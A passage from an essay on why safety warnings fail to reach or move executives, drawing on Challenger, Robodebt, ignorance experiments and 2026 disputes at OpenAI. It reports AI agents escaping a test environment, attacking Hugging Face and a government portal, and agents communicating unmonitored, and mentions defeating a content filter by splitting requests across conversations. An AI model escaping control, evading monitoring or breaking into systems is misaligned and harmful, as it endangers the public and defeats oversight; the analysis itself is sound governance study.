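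Pressure better explains the private half-hour at Thiokol. The engineers had no new data when the company reversed its advice, but an important customer had made its displeasure plain and a senior manager had asked the head of engineering to think like a manager. NASA normally demanded strong numerical evidence that a launch was safe, but Boisjoly and others felt that night that they had to prove this one was unsafe. This weakens the reply Vaughan can make, that NASA always demanded such evidence and the engineers didn't have it.

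The two explanations are therefore compatible, and each covers a different part of what happened. Investigators of the later Columbia accident also adopted Vaughan's ideas, but this is weaker support than it seems because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the relevant chapter of their report herself.

The House Committee on Science and Technology held its own inquiry and reached a third view. It mainly blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, rather than poor communication. Some information about the joints had reached NASA headquarters in 1985. If the committee is right, better reporting might have stopped this launch but left the faulty joint in use for later launches in cold weather.

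After McDonald and Boisjoly testified candidly to the commission, Thiokol reduced both men's responsibilities, which gave engineers some reason to fear for their careers. Thiokol restored McDonald's responsibilities after members of Congress protested.

### Staff at AI companies who speak up

Despite all this, many employees of AI companies are vocal about safety. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how severe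 the risks were.

Axios had two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so we cannot tell from the report what share of the staff agrees with them. The report also describes debates inside the companies, so at least some of the sources have presumably been arguing their case to colleagues as well as to Axios.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. Mills also quotes leaders of both companies expressing similar fears in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development, and Anthropic's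 head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

The executives have therefore very likely heard that their models might be dangerous. But a specific finding can fail to reach them even when a general fear does. Everybody at Larkfield might agree over lunch that AI could be catastrophic, while only one tester knows that nobody has tried split requests on Plover. Her colleagues can voice the general fear without delaying anything or criticising anyone's work, but reporting her finding would do both. An executive who hears alarming opinions every day may even come to think he is well informed about the risks of a particular launch.

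David Robinson was well placed to see how staff passed on specific findings at OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he spent three and a half years there, helped to draft the *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that the company releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear, and that this approach is too dangerous for more capable models. He wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

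Robinson complained about optimism and speed, and in the published extracts from his essay he does not accuse anyone of hiding a test result from the leadership. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which cites Business Insider, he said he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time for anything so large. If he is right, a team can produce a safety report for every launch and never find time to tell its superiors that the reports, taken together, point to a deeper problem.

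He is one former employee, and he hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the essay appeared, which partly supports that reply.

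In earlier departures, too, people spoke up and then left. When Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that he had been disagreeing with the leadership (Fortune, 2025), so his superiors had evidently heard his views. Companies should worry that after such departures, the colleagues who remain may conclude that arguing is useless and object less openly.

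### Exit agreements and what replaced them

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, and by his account the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

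These agreements restricted what people said in public after they had left, so they affected reports to superiors indirectly. A current employee could still tell her manager that a filter was weak. But being able to resign and publicly explain why gives her some leverage, and the agreements made doing so much more expensive. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

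The replacements are promises, such as the policy on raising concerns that OpenAI published in October 2024, which includes a hotline for anonymous reports. The same month, Anthropic committed in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Robinson's essay is some evidence that the change was real, since he criticised OpenAI by name within days of resigning.

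Employees will judge such promises partly by what happens to their colleagues. Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a post from 11 September in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

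OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a longer statement on 9 October, it said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, that the decisions to fire them were "not about raising safety concerns" and that it had never fired anyone for raising such concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

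The researchers disagreed. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired the three researchers for putting safety before its near-term interests. In an open letter to the board, its safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, the three said they feared the communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports.

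Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings. Most of the researchers' colleagues probably can't either, yet they have to decide what is safe to say. On OpenAI's account, staff are free to hold alarming opinions and get into trouble only for mishandling sensitive details. But a useful warning about a model usually consists of sensitive details. Unless the company tells staff precisely which details they may share, and with whom, a cautious employee may keep posting that AI is dangerous but say nothing about the test that worries her.

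## Why executives do not ask for, read or act on warnings

Suppose Larkfield's tester writes plainly that an attacker could probably defeat Plover's filter by spreading a request over several conversations. Her page reaches the chief executive, who releases Plover to everyone anyway. Perhaps he had no time to read the page, or read it and thought the tester was an alarmist. Perhaps he had promised customers a date and was unwilling to move it. Or he may have avoided reading the page because people could then blame him for the consequences.

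Whichever it was, he will probably say that he was busy, since that is the least embarrassing explanation.

### Too little time

Executives often have little time to read warnings. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria tracked 27 chief executives for 13 weeks for *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018). On average, the executives worked 62.5 hours a week and spent 72 per cent of that time in meetings. They spent the rest alone, but more than half of it came in stretches of an hour or less, which left about seven hours a week in longer stretches. Reading a hundred-page Risk Report with fifty pages of comments would take about four of those seven hours, at 400 words a page and 250 words a minute.

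What executives find time to read depends partly on their priorities, though. If Larkfield's chief executive reads eighty pages about an acquisition but never gets to the safety assessment, a shorter assessment may not help much.

### Distrust of the messenger

An executive may also read a warning and not believe it, which can be reasonable. Suppose one launch in ten has a serious flaw, and Larkfield's safety team objects to every flawed launch but also to 80 per cent of the harmless ones. The team would object to 10 flawed and 72 harmless launches out of 100, so an objection would raise the probability of a flaw only from 10 to 12 per cent. If the team objected to 10 per cent of the harmless launches instead, an objection would raise the probability to 53 per cent.

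Executives rarely know how many of their team's warnings were false alarms. If Larkfield fixes the filter because of a warning and no attack follows, the warning may look unnecessary.

Researchers who study software projects call it the "deaf effect" when a decision-maker fails to hear, ignores or overrules a report of trouble and continues a failing project. Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson described it in 2006. In experiments, participants typically play a manager who is told that a project has a serious problem and must decide whether to continue. They tend to take the report more seriously if it comes from somebody credible, or from somebody whose job is to report problems. In 2016 Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur found that participants were also more likely to heed an internal auditor they saw as a partner than one they saw as an opponent.

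Like those in the experiments on reporting bad news, these participants had nothing real at stake, so the results are better evidence that the relationship matters than of how much it matters. They also suggest that although a safety team independent of the launch has less reason to soften its findings, executives may come to see it as an opponent and discount what it tells them.

An executive can also come to distrust a researcher for reasons unrelated to the quality of the researcher's warnings. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, had helped to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property.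 In a statement on the dismissals, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Whoever is right, an executive who doubts a researcher's discretion may start to doubt his findings as well, even though an indiscreet researcher can still be correct about a model.

### Commitment to a launch date

People find it particularly hard to change a plan they chose themselves. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund first and then learned that it had done badly, while others learned that a predecessor's choice had done badly. When they had another $20 million to distribute, students who had made the poor choice gave that part about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice gave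 it about $9 million.

Larkfield's chief executive is in the first group if he announced Plover's date himself. The students may have been trying to prove that they had been right all along, and he has the same motive. He also has better reasons to keep the date: customers may have made plans around it, and a delay costs money. It is therefore hard to tell from a single decision whether he weighed those reasons or was defending his promise.

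The executive could make the two easier to tell apart by writing down, two months before the launch, which test results would make him postpone it. He would not yet know which results he will have to explain away. He could still change his mind later, but he would have to say why. A fallback plan like OpenAI's for GPT-4o would also help.

### Preferring not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested whether people avoid information that would make it uncomfortable to be selfish. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), each participant chose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous partner. In the ordinary version, option A paid the participant $6 and the partner $1, while option B paid each of them $5. Fourteen of 19 participants, or 74 per cent, chose the equal split.

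In the other version, A still paid the participant $6 and B still paid $5, but the screen did not show what the partner would get. The partner's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped between A and B. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but 14 of 32 did not. For 16 of the 32, the hidden payments were the same as in the ordinary version, and only 6 of those 16 (38 per cent) chose the equal split.

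Most people in the ordinary version were evidently willing to give up a dollar to avoid hurting somebody, but far fewer were willing to find out whether they needed to. A participant who took $6 without clicking to find out could tell herself that she might have helped her partner.

The experiment had too few participants for its exact percentages to be reliable, but many researchers have since repeated it. *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and four colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty per cent avoided easily available information, and being able to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points compared with telling people the consequences. People who chose to find out were about 7 points more altruistic than those informed automatically, which suggests that people already inclined to act on the answer are more likely to ask. Some of those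 who avoided the information may have been lazy or inattentive rather than looking for an excuse.

Another reason to stay ignorant is that it can reduce blame when a decision causes harm. In a 2014 study by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber, participants could find out how their choices would affect a partner, and an observer could punish them for those choices. When the partner did badly, observers punished participants less if they had avoided the information than if they had looked and gone ahead. When no harm resulted, observers punished participants more if they had avoided the information.

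These experiments are good evidence that ordinary people avoid unwelcome knowledge even when they can get it by pressing a button, but they do not support an estimate that 40 per cent of executives do so. The participants were mostly strangers deciding about small sums. The button gave them a complete and certain answer, whereas a safety assessment takes hours to read and may be inconclusive. An executive may also lose his job over a disaster he should have foreseen, which gives him a reason to look that the participants did not have. But he has far more than a dollar to lose if the answer is bad, and delegating gives him a respectable way of not looking.

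One result seems more likely to carry over, because it concerns how people receive information rather than how much is at stake. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Zachary Grossman (2014) varied what happened if participants did nothing. When they had to click to see the consequences, 45 per cent stayed ignorant. That fell to 25 per cent when they had to click either to see the consequences or to decline, and to 3 per cent when they had to click to avoid seeing them. Larkfield could apply this by having the head of safety present her finding aloud at the launch meeting instead of making the assessment available on request. The chief executive would then have to stop her in front of his colleagues to avoid hearing it.

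### When deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge

Some laws punish people only for what they knew. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat certain kinds of ignorance as knowledge, so that defendants cannot escape such laws by taking care not to find out.

The United States Supreme Court set out its test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It then asked an American lawyer to check its product against existing patents, but did not tell him whose design it had copied. He found no problem, but SEB did have a patent. Pentalpha argued that it had not known this when it sold the copies to American retailers.

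The court ruled against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This excludes negligent defendants, who merely should have known, and reckless ones, who know of a substantial risk and run it anyway.

If the same legal test applied to Larkfield's chief executive, he would not meet it by leaving the assessment under a pile of other papers. He might meet it if he believed that split requests would defeat the filter and told the head of safety to cancel the filter test for that reason. His conduct would be closest to Pentalpha's if he ordered an assessment that covered only single conversations, because he expected it to find nothing, and then relied on the result. The legal test is hard to meet in practice because a court needs evidence of what he believed,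 and people who avoid knowledge tend not to write down why.

*Global-Tech* was a patent case, and other laws have their own standards. Negligence is often easier to prove than wilful blindness, because it depends on what a reasonable person in the same position would have found out. Directors can also be liable for failing to set up any system for learning about dangers. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Managers had received reports of contamination, but the shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Such claims remain difficult to win, because the shareholder must prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

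### Why lawyers may advise against a written record

A lawyer may advise an executive to learn about the risks but to be careful what people write down. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. If a break-in at a hospital led to a lawsuit, a memo predicting that attackers would get past Plover's filter would help prove that Larkfield had foreseen the harm.

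Knowing about a danger could also increase the damages a company has to pay. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and they became evidence that the company had knowingly sold a dangerous car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. If a manufacturer had run no tests, it would have been harder to prove that it knew of the danger, though it might have been negligent for not testing.

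Lawyers have better reasons for caution too. Engineers write hasty messages, and a joke about "the version that kills everyone" would sound very different in court. A lawyer may therefore ask staff to stick to facts, to discuss speculative worries by telephone, or to send sensitive analyses to the legal department. Sending an analysis there may bring it under legal privilege, which lets a company withhold communications made to obtain legal advice, though not the underlying facts. Privilege also gives the company a reason to limit who sees the analysis, so Larkfield's tester might never learn whether anybody had passed on her doubt.

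But the company also loses the evidence that it behaved well. If the chief executive postponed the public launch because of the 87 per cent figure, the page recording his reasons would be his best defence. Without that page, a jury would have only his word. Destroying relevant records can also bring penalties once the company can expect a lawsuit.

Authorities have already asked OpenAI for such records. On 3 August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Altman, asking the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents and to ensure that nobody suffered for whistleblowing, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into deceptive trade practices. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes the subpoena as a demand to identify all staff who had raised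 a safety concern.

Such a demand could show which warnings OpenAI received, and a company has a reason to answer warnings properly if it knows investigators may ask for them. Such demands could also make employees reluctant to put a concern in writing, because they might become witnesses, and managers reluctant to receive one. Managers have even more reason to be reluctant if they can be held personally liable. In a separate lawsuit about harm from ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General is trying to hold Altman personally liable for what the state calls "reckless and willful conduct".

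### The 2026 warnings at OpenAI

The clearest public example of executives receiving a warning at an AI company comes from OpenAI. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in autumn 2026, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, that two employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

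The New York Times, which published the investigation, saw the employees' emails, so there is little doubt that the warning existed. The claim that nothing changed rests on two anonymous sources, who also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly each time. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article disclosed. That is a reason to read its framing carefully, but little reason to doubt that the emails are real.

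The break-in followed in July, when hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The admission supports the employees on the main point but does not show who decided against the monitoring or why.

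Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Somebody watching the agents might have stopped them on the first day. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked for a legal requirement to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, which is close to what the two employees had wanted.

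The warning looks more obviously right now than it did when it arrived. Journalists looked for earlier warnings because a disaster had happened, and nobody has counted the warnings that OpenAI's executives rejected and no harm followed. If they received fifty that spring, all worded just as urgently, this one would have been harder to pick out. But the employees were asking for monitoring, which is much cheaper than cancelling a model, so executives did not need to be certain of a disaster to agree.

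The executives' reported reply fits commitment to a launch date better than the other possible reasons for failing to act. They had time to answer and do not seem to have avoided the subject, and nothing in the report suggests that they considered the two employees unreliable. They may also have thought the danger small. OpenAI's chief scientist has since said that the company underestimated the model, and underestimating a danger makes it easier to put a deadline first.

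Outsiders who reported flaws in OpenAI's security seem to have met more distrust. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" how far they had gone to demonstrate the weakness. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, said that his team's report of a different flaw sat in the official reporting programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They were responsive, so the obstacle in his case seems to have been the programme's backlog rather than Stuckey.

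OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues and had acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers found. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster". His reported answer does not address the two employees' emails.

### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its claims "on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. No court has ruled on any of them.

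The state alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous and could behave deceptively, but tested them without proper oversight in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the state, the break-in was "entirely foreseeable".

The state makes a weaker claim about whether OpenAI knew that the agents had already escaped. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that they had got out and were misusing other organisations' resources. That phrase covers two very different failures, since staff could have had the information and done nothing, or they may never have looked. The state may have used both verbs because it did not yet know which had happened.

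*OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control before the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticises OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the trouble began two months earlier, when models in training found a way to reach the internet. It adds that a team at OpenAI noticed agents on separate tasks communicating with each other. If that is correct, the team saw a warning sign, but it may not have understood what the sign meant or told an executive.

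Courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so OpenAI can be treated in law as knowing about a danger even if its chief executive does not. This makes it easier to hold the company responsible, but a ruling that OpenAI knew might not establish whether any particular executive did.

What the company knew could affect the result. One of the state's two claims is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers had actually known of the danger when they promoted the paint, but allowed the state to prove this with circumstantial evidence. It is uncertain whether a court would apply the same standard to AI testing. The other claim is unfair competition, based partly on allegedly misleading statements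 about safety, and for this claim the state may not have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as well as court orders and the surrender of profits.

According to the state, OpenAI itself supplied the figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing, which NPR notes is higher than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure might include incidents as small as an agent contacting a website without permission, and IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. But even small incidents, if repeated, would make it harder for executives to say that nobody could have expected an escape, provided the incidents happened before July and somebody told the executives about them.

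The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety and of obstructing the investigation. It complains that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, the state probably brought its case without getting OpenAI's internal emails from the company, and its claims about the company's state of mind rest on other evidence.

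### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. The response has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems broke into places they should not have. It answers the claim that OpenAI is unusual better than the claim that it was careless, because several companies can be careless at once.

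He also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the state. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that he said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as Hugging Face. In response, the state points to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), Pusateri listed what OpenAI had done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

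Those steps are relevant to whether a judge needs to order changes, but they reveal little about what executives knew in the spring. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the two employees' account is accurate, OpenAI had received a warning months before that, when acting on it would have been much easier.

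### Which kind of failure it was

According to the newspaper, OpenAI's executives read the two employees' warning, answered it and carried on. They overruled the employees, so a better summary or a second copy of the warning would have made little difference.

Overruling a warning can be a legitimate exercise of judgement, but the public evidence does not show that it was in this case. The executives presumably had authority over the tests, but the reason they gave concerned the schedule and did not answer the employees' point about monitoring. There is also no public sign that they told the board or its Safety and Security Committee, which could have intervened. The full emails might contain a better argument than the newspaper's summary of them.

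The classification also depends on which executive's knowledge is being considered. The New York Times does not name the executives who replied. Employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Stuckey made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. If the emails stopped with executives below Altman, those executives overruled the warning and he never received it. There may also have been no formal assessment of how safe the tests were, because OpenAI's published rules concentrated on deployment. In that case, the two employees were trying to make up by email for an assessment that the company's procedure did not require.

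The lawsuit might make the full emails public, though Detrow and Myrow note that court cases let the public see inside technology companies only if the parties do not settle before trial.

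## When a finished assessment is kept from the decision-maker

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring got a reply, so they knew executives had read their emails, but Larkfield's tester might hear nothing. Suppose the safety team finishes a study showing that split requests defeat Plover's filter, and somebody between the team and the chief executive keeps it from him. When he approves the launch, he isn't ignoring or avoiding the study, because he doesn't know it exists.

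Managers routinely keep documents from chief executives, and usually they should. A manager who is filtering leaves out what she thinks the executive doesn't need, and would hand it over if he asked. She is withholding if she knows, or strongly suspects, that a finding could change his decision and holds it back for that reason. In both cases an outsider would see only that the document went no further, so investigators have to work out what she knew and why she didn't pass it on.

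### Five ways to withhold an assessment

The easiest way to withhold a finished assessment is to leave it marked as a draft. If Larkfield's procedure sends only final assessments to the chief executive, the product manager can keep the study back without having to refuse anyone's request. A real draft usually has problems that someone is fixing. If this one has no open questions and its authors have twice asked permission to finalise it, it is probably being kept in draft for another reason.

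He could also have the study narrowed. A new version that covers only single conversations replaces the old one, and every sentence in it is true. Companies have good reasons to limit a study, for instance to the features customers will get. The timing helps to tell the difference, because shrinking the scope the week after split requests turn out to work is much more suspicious than setting it before anyone has results.

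Sending a finding for further study is harder to judge, since surprising results need checking. The judgement depends on whether the new study can finish before the decision and whether the company takes precautions in the meantime. If Plover launches on the original date while a three-month study is under way, Larkfield has in effect decided without the finding.

Or the product manager might send the study to a lawyer, mark it as privileged and tell the safety team not to circulate it. Lawyers often restrict circulation for sound reasons. But it would be odd if the communications department could read the study and the executive who has to approve the launch could not.

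Lastly, he can leave the study unchanged and control what goes into the paper sent to the decision-maker. The paper might mention that the safety team has assessed the filter, without giving the result. Hurried authors make omissions like this by accident, so earlier versions are useful evidence. If the result was in Monday's version but missing from Wednesday's, an investigator can ask who deleted it.

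The most convincing evidence that someone withheld an assessment intentionally is a message that gives the real reason for withholding it, or a false statement to someone who would otherwise have objected. A gap in the paperwork is much weaker evidence, because overworked people also leave gaps.

### Robodebt and the advice Cabinet did not see

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. From 2015 it compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records, divided evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $13,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year, her income would be $500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have left $6,500 unreported. Unless she could show otherwise, the government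 would demand some of her benefits back.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, devised the Robodebt scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Document library* lists an internal Social Services advice of 18 December 2014 "stating not within legislation". The warning at first reached Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes a minute of 12 February 2015 informing him that Social Services thought the law would have to change. On 20 February he authorised the officials to develop the proposal further.

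Less than five weeks later, the proposal that went to the Cabinet committee on spending left out the warning and did not mention averaging. It stated that the way the government assessed income would not change, and its checklist indicated that no new legislation was needed. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it would. It concluded that he deliberately misled them and that this was corrupt conduct. Social Services dropped its objection, and its secretary, Finn Pratt, signed the proposal. The investigators also criticised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, for not making sure her staff were satisfied that the scheme was lawful.

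Withnell could leave the legal advice with Social Services, which had written it, as long as he persuaded them that it was about a different scheme. The same could happen at Larkfield if the product manager told the safety team that Plover would go only to vetted customers. The team would then have no reason to press its warning about a public launch, and the product manager could prepare one while the study sat in the shared files, open to everyone.

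The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law go to ministers with the proposal. Including "any" advice leaves officials less room to decide that an old advice no longer applies. But ministers might not read the attachment. Morrison's department alone had 51 proposals in that budget, and according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, committee members worked mainly from the finance department's summaries and gave little attention to the attached proposals. The Royal Commission's recommendation for more specific wording in the checklist may therefore matter more. The government has reportedly implemented both recommendations.

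### How two inquiries disagreed about intent

The two inquiries shared most of their evidence about Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of Human Services, but reached opposite conclusions. InQueensland (2023) reported that the Royal Commission found she knew the proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent because Morrison wanted the plan and the savings depended on averaging. The Commission thought someone so senior could hardly have missed the change.

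The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought Campbell could have missed the problem. She ran a department of about 34,000 people, had delegated the scheme to a deputy, Malisa Golightly, and was concentrating on the costs of dozens of budget measures. She also relied on Social Services to get the law right. Pratt had missed the problem too, although his department was responsible for the law, and nobody suggested that he meant to deceive Cabinet.

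The investigators' argument about motive is less persuasive. They found it almost inconceivable that a successful official would risk her career by deceiving ministers when somebody would probably soon discover that the scheme was unlawful. But people who deceive others often misjudge the risk of discovery, and the same reasoning would make Withnell's conduct look improbable too. The difference is that he made a false statement to particular people, while the case against her rested on what she must have noticed.

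Morrison's position was different, because he had read the warning in February and could have asked in March why it had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him. It accepted that he had relied on the summary and Pratt's signature, and reasoned that if he had asked, his officials would only have reassured him. They might well have, but the question would also have given someone at Social Services a reason to look at the 2014 advice again.

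The investigators found that two of the six, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in corrupt conduct. They did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions made during the investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial. They agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how officials had run the scheme, but serious maladministration does not by itself amount to corruption.

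### An Ombudsman, a consultant's report and a draft

By January 2017 the public was complaining about the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to the Royal Commission, Social Services gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice, but combined it with later advice and falsely said that the original concerned a different proposal. It withheld the instructions the lawyers had worked from in 2014, which would have shown that this was untrue. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully.

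Human Services had meanwhile considered getting an outside legal opinion. On 21 January Golightly wrote that she was not sure she wanted to "scare the horses" by asking for one. Two days later the department's chief lawyer recommended a review of the whole process, and Golightly in effect turned it down. Her email of 21 January is unusually good evidence of a motive for not requesting an assessment, but not of a motive for withholding one. The Royal Commission had believed that Campbell stopped the lawyers' work. The later investigation found no evidence of this, and cited an email in which Campbell wrote that the scheme had to be "in accordance with the law".

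The consulting firm PwC presented the findings of its assessment in slides to the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, on 22 May 2017, but never delivered the nearly complete report that Human Services had ordered and later paid for. The Royal Commission thought the report more damaging than the slides. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the slides had shown the minister the same failings, and that the department feared the report would leak or become public under freedom-of-information law. It considered Golightly the most likely person to have cancelled delivery, but she had died before either inquiry began, so neither could question her.

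If the later account is right, officials withheld the document from the public but told the decision-maker what it had found. This is better than what happened to the 2014 advice, but a slide presentation leaves a successor less to check once the people who heard it have left their posts.

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that the scheme was unlawful. The draft stayed in the department's legal branch for many months, and nobody passed it to the secretary or the minister, according to The Canberra Times. Campbell was by then secretary of Social Services, and one of its lawyers testified that staff were reluctant or afraid to give her bad news. Campbell said she first learned of the draft in November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly. The scheme had continued until shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised the government that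 parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. If someone had finalised the draft and sent it to the secretary or the minister in 2018, the government might have stopped the scheme a year earlier.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials either have draft legal advice finalised within three months or record their decision not to, with reasons. An AI company could adopt this rule for safety assessments, though three months would be far too long before most launches. The rule also needs to name a recipient, because final advice can remain in the legal branch as easily as a draft.

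### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

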